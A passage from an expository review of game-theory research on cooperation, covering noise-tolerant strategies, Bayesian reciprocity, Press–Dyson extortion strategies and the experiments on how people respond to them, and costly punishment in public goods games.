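Contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift differ most when players misread each other. If a contrite player wrongly believes that its partner has defected, it retaliates, believing this is justified. The partner sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates too. Each now considers itself the injured party, and they alternate defections as two tit-for-tat players would, averaging 2.5. Win-stay, lose-shift does not track fault, so it recovers from a misreading the same way it does from a slip. Contrition is therefore the better remedy when both players can see what happened, but it works poorly when they disagree about it.

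The best way to handle mistakes also depends on whether the partner has a way of handling them. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found generosity highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, and contrition even more effective against players who had. Contrition repairs only a player's own mistakes, whereas generosity can repair either player's. When a contrite player defects by mistake against plain tit-for-tat, it accepts one retaliation and cooperation resumes. When the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the contrite player retaliates, tit-for-tat copies the retaliation, and the two begin alternating defections.

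Mistakes can also come from outside the relationship. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, studied players with several partners at once, whose experience with one partner can affect how they treat another. When it did, cooperation required more forgiveness.

### What evolves when players make mistakes

A strategy that handles noise well may still be unable to establish itself among defectors. Sigmund and the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak discovered this by accident in simulations published in 1992. They filled a population with 100 strategies that forgave defections to randomly chosen degrees, and let the higher scorers multiply. According to Discover, generous strategies won the first runs, but only because the random number generator Nowak had written produced tit-for-tat too often. After he corrected it, unconditional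 defection consistently took over.

Adding a small amount of tit-for-tat, about 1 per cent of the starting population, reversed the outcome. For roughly 100 generations unconditional defectors still dominated by exploiting players who forgave too much, while tit-for-tat survived in small numbers. Once these players had almost disappeared, the defectors mostly played each other and tit-for-tat, and tit-for-tat spread. Generous tit-for-tat then replaced tit-for-tat because it lost less to mistakes, and it was firmly established by about generation 300. Sigmund compared tit-for-tat to a police force that makes cooperation possible and then dies out.

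Strictness has to come first because generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift lose more to defectors than tit-for-tat does. Suppose, as in Axelrod and Hamilton's argument about clusters, that a few newcomers play some of their matches among themselves. In a very long game, generous tit-for-tat does better than the defectors around it only if more than a seventh of its matches are with its own kind. Win-stay, lose-shift needs more than a fifth. Tit-for-tat loses almost nothing to a defector, so nearly any clustering is enough, even though noise reduces its earnings from its own kind to 2.25.

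The 1992 simulations included only strategies that respond to the partner's last move, which left out win-stay, lose-shift. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) allowed strategies to respond to both players' last moves and kept adding mutants. The runs took very different courses but frequently ended with win-stay, lose-shift dominant. It too needed a stricter strategy, either tit-for-tat or grim trigger, to remove the defectors first.

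Which forgiving strategy wins depends on the payoffs and on which mistakes the simulation includes. Boerlijst and colleagues gave each player a standing and a memory of one round, and started each run with unconditional defectors. With T lowered to 3.5, contrite tit-for-tat or a close relative took over in 71 of 100 runs, and win-stay, lose-shift or a relative took over in 20. The other nine settled into a strategy that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With T raised to 5.5, where win-stay, lose-shift is unstable, contrite strategies won 79 runs. Players made the wrong move once in a thousand moves but never misread one another, and misreading is the kind of mistake that contrite strategies handle worst.

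None of these victories need be permanent, because a generous population, like a tit-for-tat one, can drift towards unconditional cooperation, which lets defectors back in. Defection then lasts until mutation produces a cluster of strict reciprocators. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, measured how long each phase lasts in donation games where the cost was 95 per cent of the benefit. Mutation shortened the periods of defection in all populations, because the reciprocators arrived sooner. It also shortened the periods of cooperation in populations of 100, but tended to lengthen them in populations of 500 or 1,000, because a varied mix of reciprocators slowed the drift towards unconditional cooperation. Under strong selection, a population of 1,000 cooperated nearly all the time when between 0.5 and 5 per cent of players mutated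 each generation.

This weakens the older view that reciprocity can evolve only when helpers give up little relative to what recipients gain. Cooperation persisted even when helpers gave up 95 per cent of what recipients gained, a level at which win-stay, lose-shift is far from stable. But the simulations assumed endless games and very little noise, with players departing from a firm intention about once in 10,000 moves. They also made mutants disproportionately likely to have probabilities of cooperating close to 0 or 1. When Nowak removed that bias, the process reached the maximum payoff in few of the games.

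### Inferring intentions instead of copying moves

All the strategies so far apply a fixed rule to the last round or two. A person who receives one unkind reply from an old friend will usually consider the years before it. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a strategy that does something similar. Their Bayesian Reciprocator estimates what kind of player its partner is, and values the partner's payoff in proportion to its belief that the partner is another Bayesian Reciprocator. With a single partner, it chooses the move that maximises

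own payoff + (belief × partner's payoff).

In a donation game it therefore cooperates if its belief exceeds c/b. It starts with a belief of 0.5, which is optimistic about a stranger, and updates this belief by Bayes' rule after every move.

Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so that the strategy helps when its belief is above 1/3. Suppose also that the alternatives are a selfish player and an unconditional altruist, each with a prior probability of 0.25, and that one move in twenty is a mistake. If the partner withholds help on its first move, the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.09 and the strategy stops helping. If the partner helps once and then withholds without provocation, the belief returns to 0.5 and the strategy keeps helping. After three helpful moves, a single refusal leaves the belief at about 0.67. The strategy thus forgives more readily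 as evidence of good intentions accumulates, whereas generous tit-for-tat forgives at the same rate however long the partner has cooperated.

A Bayesian Reciprocator must also recognise justified retaliation. If Bob has just refused to help Alice and she then refuses to help him, another Bayesian Reciprocator would have done the same, so Bob learns much less from her refusal about whether she is selfish. To work this out, Bob must model what Alice believes about him, including what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this endless regress by having each pair keep a single record of what both players have seen, on the assumption that both saw the same thing.

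They tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against unconditional defection, unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay/lose-shift, Forgiver and an extortionate strategy. They used a Moran process with rare mutations to determine how common each would be in a population of 100. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, the most common cooperative strategy was win-stay/lose-shift when players moved simultaneously and Forgiver when they took turns. Both gave way to unconditional defection unless errors were rare and helpers gave up little. When the Bayesian Reciprocator was included, it was the most common strategy in nearly all conditions tested, under either order of moves. The older cooperative strategies broke down completely once the error rate exceeded 0.1, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still prevailed at two to three times that rate.

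They also tested it against selfish and altruistic players in games whose payoffs and options changed every round, where a rule such as "copy the last move" has no clear meaning. It became the most common type when pairs met at least three times, and in nine-round games it outcompeted selfish players at error rates of up to 0.3.

Misreadings did more damage. In a version where players met only once but watched how others behaved, selfish players won when observers misread at least 7.5 per cent of actions. Like contrite players, Bayesian Reciprocators go wrong when they disagree about the facts without realising it.

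The comparison also favours the Bayesian Reciprocator because its prior list of possible types matched the types in the tournament exactly, so it only had to work out which of them it was facing. The results are good evidence that weighing a partner's whole record works better than reacting to the last move when noise is heavy, but they do not show how well the method works against strategies that its designers did not foresee. The Bayesian Reciprocator also exploits partners once it is sure they are unconditional altruists, because its formula gives no weight to their payoffs.

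### When optimism pays

Generosity gains points in matches with other reciprocators and loses them in matches with defectors, so its value depends on how common each is and how long relationships last. Suppose one generous player joins a population of tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors. In a very long game, where a mistake is certain to happen eventually, a player who forgives one defection in three does better than tit-for-tat as long as defectors make up less than 69 per cent of its partners. If w is 0.9 and players slip once in a hundred moves, most matches finish before anyone slips, so there is less damage to repair. Compared with tit-for-tat, a player who then forgives a quarter of defections gains about 0.4 points with each tit-for-tat partner but loses 2.25 with each defector, so it does better overall only if defectors make up less than roughly 15 per cent of its partners.

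Generous tit-for-tat loses so much to defectors because it forgives an unconditional defector as often in the hundredth round as in the second. A strategy with a longer memory can stop forgiving a partner who keeps defecting. Borufsen's program did this in Axelrod's second tournament, and the Bayesian Reciprocator does it by updating its beliefs. This limits what a persistent defector can gain, but a partner who deliberately defects no more often than an honest player would by accident is much harder to detect.

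## Extortionate strategies and the split of the gains

Two reciprocators who repair their mistakes share the gains from cooperation equally. But a player who defects now and then, while cooperating often enough to keep its partner cooperative, gets more than half. The computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed how to do this systematically in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). Their method requires remembering only the previous round, and it fixes the ratio between the two players' gains whatever the partner does.

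### How one player can fix the ratio

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round: both cooperated, only the partner defected, only the player defected, or both defected. In that order, tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). The opening move does not affect the result below if the game is long enough.

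A player's surplus is its score minus P, the payoff for mutual defection. Suppose a player wants its surplus to be three times its partner's. After each round, it calculates a gap, which is its own surplus in that round minus three times its partner's. It then adds 1/26 of the gap to 1 if it just cooperated, or to 0 if it just defected. The result is its probability of cooperating in the next round.

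| Last round | Own surplus | Partner's surplus | Gap | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| **Only the partner defected** | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| **Only the player defected** | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the four probabilities in Press and Dyson's example. They proved the relation with matrix algebra, and called the family zero-determinant strategies because the proof works by making a determinant equal zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a simpler argument. From one round to the next, the player's overall probability of cooperating changes by 1/26 of the expected gap. That probability stays between 0 and 1, so over N rounds the changes add up to at most 1 in either direction,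 and their average is at most 1/N. In a very long game the average gap is therefore zero, so the player's surplus is three times the partner's, however the partner chooses its moves.

Against a partner who always cooperates, this strategy cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the partner averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are about 2.73 and 0.91, which matches the extortion factor of 3. Against an unconditional defector, the extortioner soon stops cooperating and both average 1.

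Tit-for-tat is the member of the family with a factor of 1. The gap is then the difference between the two players' payoffs, which is 0, −5, 5 and 0 in the four cases. Adding 1/5 of this difference, instead of 1/26, gives the probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat therefore enforces equal average scores.

Other strategies in the family fix the partner's score at any chosen value between P and R, although no player can fix its own score this way. *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), on the website Edge, includes Press's account of finding these strategies by accident. He was searching for stable strategies with a program that kept crashing because it was built on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects the player's own score. Nowak and Sigmund replied there that they had already known how to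 fix a partner's score, but not about the larger family.

The exact ratio requires an endless game. For games that may end after any round, Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, worked out which relations between the two expected scores a player can enforce, and found that remembering more than one round does not let a player enforce any others. With the usual payoffs, a player can enforce a factor of 3 if w, the probability of another round, is at least 9/13, which means an average of 3.25 rounds. A factor of 1.5 requires w to be at least 6/7, or seven rounds on average. Tit-for-tat can enforce exact equality only if the game never ends, because it cannot win back the five points it loses when a defector exploits its opening move.

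### Giving in or refusing

Suppose the partner starts by always defecting and then adjusts its strategy in small steps, keeping any change that raises its own score. Each gain it makes raises the extortioner's score by three times as much, and it does best by cooperating every time. Press and Dyson simulated ten partners of this kind against an extortioner with a factor of 5. All ten ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extortioner 3.94 points a round and the partner 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that every such partner ends up cooperating fully. There is also a limit to how much an extortioner can demand, because as the factor grows the partner's best score falls towards 1, which it can get by defecting.

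A partner who understands what the extortioner is doing can instead defect, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. With an extortion factor of 3, a partner who refuses to cooperate gives up 0.91 points a round, and the extortioner loses 2.73.

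Refusing is useful only if the extortioner notices and can change its strategy. If it has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, resistance only hurts the partner. The better share goes to whichever player can keep its strategy fixed while the other adapts, so a partner can also use a fixed strategy against an extortioner. Suppose the partner always cooperates after the extortioner cooperates, cooperates with probability 2/11 after being exploited, and cooperates with probability 4/11 after mutual defection. Against this strategy, an extortioner averages 2.5 with an extortion factor of 3, 2.71 with a factor of 1.5, and 3 with a factor of 1, so it does best by giving up extortion. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) calls strategies that resist extortion in this way "unbending".

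The extortioner has an advantage because it understands the game in a way its partner does not and can commit itself to a strategy. Both players have the same moves and payoffs, so either could have been the extortioner. A longer memory would not protect the partner. Press and Dyson proved that, against a player who remembers only one round, anything a partner can achieve by remembering more it can also achieve by remembering one round. Press suggested that if both players understand the game, each can hold the other's score at 3 and threaten to lower it if the other stops doing the same. Neither could then gain by cheating, because neither would control its own score.

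### Extortioners in an evolving population

Press and Dyson used the term "evolutionary" for a partner that adjusts its play to raise its score. Sigmund and Nowak objected that such a partner adapts, whereas evolution happens to populations. The difference matters because a successful strategy becomes common in a population and so meets itself more often. If two players each enforce a surplus three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero. In practice, two extortioners eventually defect in the same round, after which neither cooperates again.

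Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, give the example of a strategy that holds every partner's score at 2. It beats win-stay, lose-shift by 2.45 to 2 in a match. But two players using it get only 2 each, while two win-stay, lose-shift players get 3 each, so under the replicator equation win-stay, lose-shift drives it to extinction from any starting mixture. The outcome changes if the coercive players can recognise and cooperate with one another. They can then displace unconditional defectors if they make up more than a fifth of the population at the start. Adami and Hintze expect such an advantage to be short-lived, because other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition.

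Extortioners do better in very small populations, where lowering a rival's payoff helps nearly as much as raising one's own. In the donation game, Hilbe and colleagues calculated that win-stay, lose-shift outscores extortioners once the population is larger than the extortion factor plus one. In larger populations, extortioners can still help cooperation start, much as tit-for-tat does. They earn as much as unconditional defectors in a population of defectors, so they can spread by chance, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace them.

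Extortion can last longer when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as animals and the microbes that live inside them, because extortioners then never meet each other. In one of Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, hosts that evolved more slowly than their microbes ended up with more than 90 per cent of the surplus. The microbes adapted to their hosts by evolving to cooperate, while the hosts changed too slowly to make concessions in return.

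The same family contains generous strategies, which use R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, as the baseline for scores instead of P. A generous player keeps its own shortfall from R at a fixed multiple of its partner's. If the multiple is 3, an unconditional defector averages 2.23 and the generous player 0.69. The defector outscores the generous player, but it would have earned 3 by cooperating. In the earlier example, the partner that an extortioner does best to treat fairly uses this strategy.

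Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which of these strategies can resist replacement once everyone in a population uses them. They studied the donation game with weak selection, and called a strategy robust if no mutant's chance of taking over a population of N players exceeds 1/N. Within this family, a strategy is robust if it is generous and its multiple is above 1 but no more than (2N − 1)/(N + 1), which is just under 2 in a large population. Robust players bear more of the loss than their partners do, but less than twice as much. Tit-for-tat, with a multiple of 1, falls just outside the range. Generous tit-for-tat at its highest safe rate of forgiveness, where the generous player bears the entire loss, is also outside it.

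Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations of 100 that started with extortionate strategies, and on average these evolved to generosity. When mutants could use any memory-one strategy, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Hilbe and colleagues found large populations settling on different cooperative strategies, close to win-stay, lose-shift, but Stewart and Plotkin identified a strategy that selection favours as a replacement for win-stay, lose-shift. Both teams agree that extortion does not last in a large single population.

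### People facing extortionate programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and two were generous, with the same factors. The payoffs were the standard ones, listed in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, with each point worth 10 cents. Against all four programs, students earned the most by cooperating in every round.

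The extortioners outscored their human partners but averaged only 1.92 and 2.08 points a round, while the generous programs averaged 2.35 and 2.37. Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against extortioners and 68 per cent against generous programs. A third of the students facing extortioners never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs. When a student cooperated 10 percentage points less often, the stronger extortioner lost 0.29 points a round and the student lost 0.11, so withholding cooperation worked as a costly punishment.

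Some students may not have worked out that cooperating would earn them more, but this alone does not explain the difference, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. Against a generous program, the most profitable choice also gave both players equal scores, whereas against an extortioner a student had to choose between money and fairness. More than half the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

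In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play against either the stronger extortioner or the stronger generous program. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether students knew they were playing a computer. When students did not know, the generous program earned more at both lengths. When they knew, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds the extortioner averaged 2.94 and the generous program 2.26. The extortioner's average rose to 3.13 in the last 60 of those rounds, more than mutual cooperation would have earned.

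The ultimatum reading predicts this pattern, since there is little point in punishing a program to change its behavior. But Wang and colleagues suggest that people may also care less about being treated unfairly by a machine, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It does show that people can learn to accept extortion if they have enough time and do not think they are facing a person.

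Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five small open-weight language models play 30-round games against the same four programs. The three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, cooperated on average 29 percentage points more often with generous programs than with extortioners. Against extortioners they mostly ended up in mutual defection. This resembles the students' refusal, though in the paper's examples one of these models defects because it has calculated only the payoff from the next round. The two non-reasoning models hardly distinguished between extortion and generosity, and one of them cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. All five models are far weaker than the best current ones, so the results are weak evidence of how the best models would respond.

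### People as extortioners

People seldom extort one another in an ordinary repeated game. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had pairs of students play 49 rounds. Among pairs offered no bonus, they identified nine players whose results fitted a generous strategy and none who seemed to be extortioners. In other pairs, a player could win an extra €10 by finishing at least 10 per cent ahead. Some of these players behaved like extortioners and did not become more cooperative when their partners retaliated. They earned less from the game than the generous players did, so extortion paid only because of the bonus. Becks and Milinski inferred these strategies from the relation between cooperation and payoffs in selected pairs, which is weaker evidence than knowing the strategy a program follows.

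An extortioner also has to resist the temptation to defect every time. Against a partner who always cooperates, an extortioner with a factor of 3 earns 3.73, but it could earn 5 by always defecting. A partner who sees only the last move cannot tell an agreed share of defections from the start of complete exploitation. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, tested whether this matters in a related game where only one of the two players can extort and players meet a new partner each round. Of the 29 would-be extortioners whose partners could see how often they had cooperated in the past, 10 earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. None of the 27 whose partners could see only their previous move did.

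## Altruistic punishment and the experiments on people

A student who stopped cooperating with an extortionate program lowered only the program's payoff and their own. In the four-player public goods game, a player who retaliates by contributing nothing lowers the remaining contributors' payoffs as much as the free rider's, and those contributors can't tell the retaliation from more free riding.

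A group version of tit-for-tat also needs a rule for how many defections to tolerate. If players contribute only when everyone contributed in the previous round, a single free rider or a single mistake ends cooperation for the whole group. Mistakes also happen more often in larger groups. If each player makes one mistake in a hundred rounds, somebody makes a mistake in 2 per cent of rounds in a pair, but in almost 10 per cent in a group of ten. If players in a group of four instead keep contributing as long as two of the other three did, one player can free ride permanently.

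Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. Suppose three players start by contributing all 20 of their tokens and then match the average of what the other members last gave, while a fourth never gives anything. The three players' contributions fall to 13.3 tokens each in the second round, 8.9 in the third and about 0.5 in the tenth. Contributions in real groups decline in much the same way. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve public goods experiments in which players began by contributing 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens on average. In the final round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 players contributed nothing.

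### What makes punishment altruistic

Contributors could avoid hurting one another if they could take money from the free rider alone. Altruistic punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce a cheat's, with no material gain in return. Several other ways of hurting a partner resemble it.

| Act | Effect on the actor in that round | Later return to the actor | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
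| **Tit-for-tat's defection in a pair** | Gain | The partner may cooperate again | The partner |
| **Withholding a contribution in a group** | Gain | Uncertain, since others may stop contributing too | Every other member |
| **Deterrence by an interested party** | Loss | The cheat treats the actor better | The cheat |
| **Altruistic punishment** | Loss | None | The cheat |
| **Spite** | Loss | None | Anyone, including cooperators |

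A tit-for-tat player gives up nothing by retaliating, because defecting earns more than cooperating in that round whatever the partner does. A shopkeeper who pays a lawyer to pursue a thief does give up money, but may recover it if thieves then avoid the shop. A spiteful player wants to be ahead of others, and can gain 2 tokens on a rival by spending 1 to remove 3, whether or not the rival cheated. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* contrasts players who punish because unfairness angers them with players who punish to win, and predicts that competitive punishment will not raise contributions.

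Punishment is called "altruistic" because of its consequences, whatever the punisher's motive. In an example from Elster (2005), A punishes B for defecting, and B then behaves better towards C. The punishment has left A worse off and C better off, even if A was just angry and never thought about C.

Fehr and Henrich use the term strong reciprocity for the wider tendency to repay gifts and punish unfairness even in anonymous, one-time encounters. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, contrasts this with weak reciprocity, which covers strategies such as tit-for-tat that benefit the player who uses them. Weak reciprocity works best when relationships are long, groups are small and everyone knows who did what. Researchers became interested in strong reciprocity because people also cooperate when these conditions do not hold.

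### Fehr and Gächter's experiments

To distinguish altruistic punishment from deterrence, an experimenter has to stop punishers from benefiting when a cheat reforms. Fehr and Gächter did this in experiments they ran in Zurich in 1996 and published in 2000. For 72 of their 112 students, a computer drew new groups of four from a pool of 24 in every round. The other 40 stayed in the same groups throughout. All played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in varying order, and knew how long each set would last.

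In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could then assign up to ten points to each of the others. Every point removed 10 per cent of the target's income from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. Suppose that three players contributed everything and a free rider has 44 tokens. If each contributor spends 1 token on one point, the free rider keeps 30.8, less than the 32 they would have had by contributing. But purely selfish players would not spend that token, so in a group of them nobody would punish and nobody would contribute.

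The table shows the average contributions, out of 20 tokens.

| | Without punishment, all rounds | With punishment, all rounds | Without punishment, last round | With punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reshuffled groups** | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Fixed groups** | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of the players in fixed groups contributed everything, whereas 53 per cent of the same players contributed nothing in the last round without it. The reshuffled groups never settled on a common standard. In their last round with punishment, the most common contribution, 15 tokens, accounted for only 14 per cent of choices.

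High contributors did most of the punishing, and mostly punished people who gave less than the others. In the fixed groups, players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the other members' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. At that rate, a free rider with 44 tokens would keep 14. Players who gave more than the average received far fewer points, and the number did not vary significantly with how much more they gave.

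Much of punishment's effect on contributions came from the threat of it. When Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment halfway through a session, contributions jumped at once, before anyone had punished anyone. Players who had held something back also tended to contribute more after being punished. They raised their contributions in 89 per cent of cases in fixed groups, by 4.6 tokens on average, and in 78 per cent of cases in reshuffled groups, by 3.8 tokens.

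The fixed groups are weak evidence of altruism because a selfish player might punish as an investment. When a member of a fixed group contributes 4.6 tokens more, each of the others receives an extra 1.8 tokens in the next round, which more than covers the price of one point. In reshuffled groups, an increase of 3.8 tokens gives about 1.5 to each of three other people, and the punisher is very unlikely to be among them.

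Fehr and Gächter removed even that small chance in two further sessions of six rounds, where no two students met twice while punishment was available. Contributions and punishment were much the same as in the ordinary reshuffled groups, and students still punished in the final round. Their 2002 follow-up, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, also reshuffled the groups but used a simpler rule, under which each unit spent on punishment took three from the target. Contributions again rose when players could punish. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes a version by Fudenberg and Pathak that kept the punishment hidden until the experiment was over. Players punished about as much as when others could see it immediately, although hidden punishment could not change anyone's behaviour during the game. These results make it hard to explain the punishment as an attempt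 to deter others for the punisher's own gain.

Fehr and Gächter thought that anger caused people to punish free riders. They asked 33 students who had not taken part to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 tokens, and to rate their anger from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.7 if the other three members, including the student, had given 14 to 18 tokens, and 3.8 if they had given 3 to 7. Students who imagined being the free rider expected even more anger from others, with averages of 6.3 and 4.2. Anger, like punishment, therefore increased with the gap between the free rider's contribution and everyone else's. But the students only imagined these encounters and could not punish anyone, so their ratings are indirect evidence that anger causes punishment.

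### Whether punishment pays

Punishment destroys money, so higher contributions do not guarantee higher earnings. When a punisher spends one token to take three from another player, the group loses four. A contributed token adds only 0.6 to the group's income. Each token spent on punishment must therefore bring about nearly 7 tokens of extra contributions for the group to break even, which is difficult in a short game.

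In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups with punishment earned about 40 per cent less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment were ahead from the fourth round, and by the last round they earned about 20 per cent more. Reshuffled groups with punishment moved ahead only in the last two rounds and finished about 10 per cent ahead.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that groups with punishment often earn less overall in short experiments, but their earnings tend to rise as cooperation increases and players need to punish less. When Gächter, Renner and Sefton had fixed groups play for 50 rounds in 2008, groups with punishment earned more than those without it. In *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Bryner quotes Gächter's explanation that "punishment just works as a threat" in the long run, so people rarely have to use it. *Expressed disapproval does not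 sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* similarly reports that groups with punishment earned less than the other groups in the early rounds, but only their earnings rose steadily.

People who punish may not gain from it, even if their group does. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. A cooperator paid 1 unit to give the partner 2 units in one version of the game and 3 in another. A defector took 1 unit from the partner. Some students could also pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

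With this option, cooperation rose from 21 to 52 per cent of decisions in the version with the smaller benefit, and from 43 to 60 per cent in the other. Average earnings did not change significantly. In the first version, each cooperative move added 1 unit to the pair's total, a defection added nothing, and a punishment subtracted 5. Students punished in 7.6 per cent of decisions, which removed an average of 0.38 units per decision and cancelled the gain of 0.31 from the extra cooperation.

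The students who punished most tended to earn least, and in the first version the five highest earners never punished. Among students whose partner had just defected, the more successful ones were less likely to punish and usually defected in return, as tit-for-tat does, so unlucky pairings don't fully explain the difference in earnings. If the partner is about to defect again, defecting leaves both players with 0 in that round, while punishing leaves the punisher with −2 and the partner with −3. Compared with defecting, punishing therefore costs the punisher 2 units to take 3 from the partner, a much worse ratio than 1 for 4.

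*When Punishment Pays* replies that this design has little bearing on groups. In a pair, a player can already retaliate precisely by defecting, so costly punishment adds nothing. In a group, it is the only way to target a cheat. Students in the experiment also could not cooperate in a round if they chose to punish, whereas players in public goods experiments usually contribute first and then decide whether to punish. Both points are sound, so Dreber and colleagues' result should not be applied to groups. But the reply also assumes that pairs easily reach full cooperation through tit-for-tat, and the students without the punishment option cooperated in fewer than half of their decisions. Punishment could therefore have raised pairs' earnings by increasing cooperation, but it did not raise them.

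Dreber and colleagues object that many earlier experiments did not let players retaliate against a punisher. In their own experiments, punishment sometimes provoked counter-punishment that ruined both players. They suggest that costly punishment might have evolved for other purposes, such as establishing dominance, a purpose that would matter most where one side is stronger.

### Whether people punish this way outside the laboratory

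Guala accepts that people in experiments punish free riders at a cost to themselves, but he separates the narrow conclusion that the experiments measure a real motive from the wider conclusion that costly punishment sustains cooperation in ordinary life. He argues that the field evidence does not support the wider conclusion. He finds no evidence that the small egalitarian societies studied by anthropologists enforce cooperation this way. Historical communities that managed shared resources typically set up institutions that spared individuals the burden of punishing, and arranged for people to keep dealing with one another so that sanctions less burdensome to the punisher would work.

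One possible reply is that people seldom have to carry out an effective threat. If cheats expect punishment and behave, an anthropologist could spend years in a village without seeing any. Gächter explains the 50-round experiment this way, and if he is right, the rarity of punishment alone doesn't show that it is unimportant. But this also makes the wider claim harder to test, because a society with an effective threat looks much like one where nobody would punish. To tell them apart, researchers would need to find out what happens when somebody cheats.

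In the field cases that researchers cite, punishing someone does not always require much sacrifice. Fehr and Gächter mention the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas and expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. The punishment targeted individuals, as in the experiments, but refusing to sing with someone is a small sacrifice. The case fits Guala's description of low-cost sanctions at least as well as it fits the idea of costly punishment.

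Warfare may be a better counterexample. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, cite 2011 work by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd, who concluded that punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in warfare among people without a state. Alam and Rai themselves agree with Guala on how common such punishment is. They note recent research suggesting that punishment by people the offence did not harm is common in laboratories but rare elsewhere, especially before modern states.

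### Punishing those who contribute

Most of the early experiments took place in western Europe and the United States. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann et al. (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Fixed groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token a player spent on punishment took three from the player punished.

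Students in all 16 cities punished free riders, and the severity varied only moderately. Antisocial punishment, which means paying to punish someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher, varied widely. Students in Boston did this least and those in Muscat did it most. In some cities, students punished high contributors as harshly as free riders. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities.

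| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| **Copenhagen** | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| **Minsk** | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| **Istanbul** | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| **Riyadh** | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In 11 of the 16 cities, contributions were higher with punishment, though the evidence was weak in some of them. In the other five the difference was not statistically significant, and in three of those, Muscat, Riyadh and Athens, the average was slightly lower with punishment. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Among groups with the same starting contributions, an extra point of punishment aimed at free riders was associated with later contributions about 0.5 tokens higher. An extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with later contributions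 2.2 tokens lower, or 1.3 lower when Herrmann et al. compared only groups from the same city.

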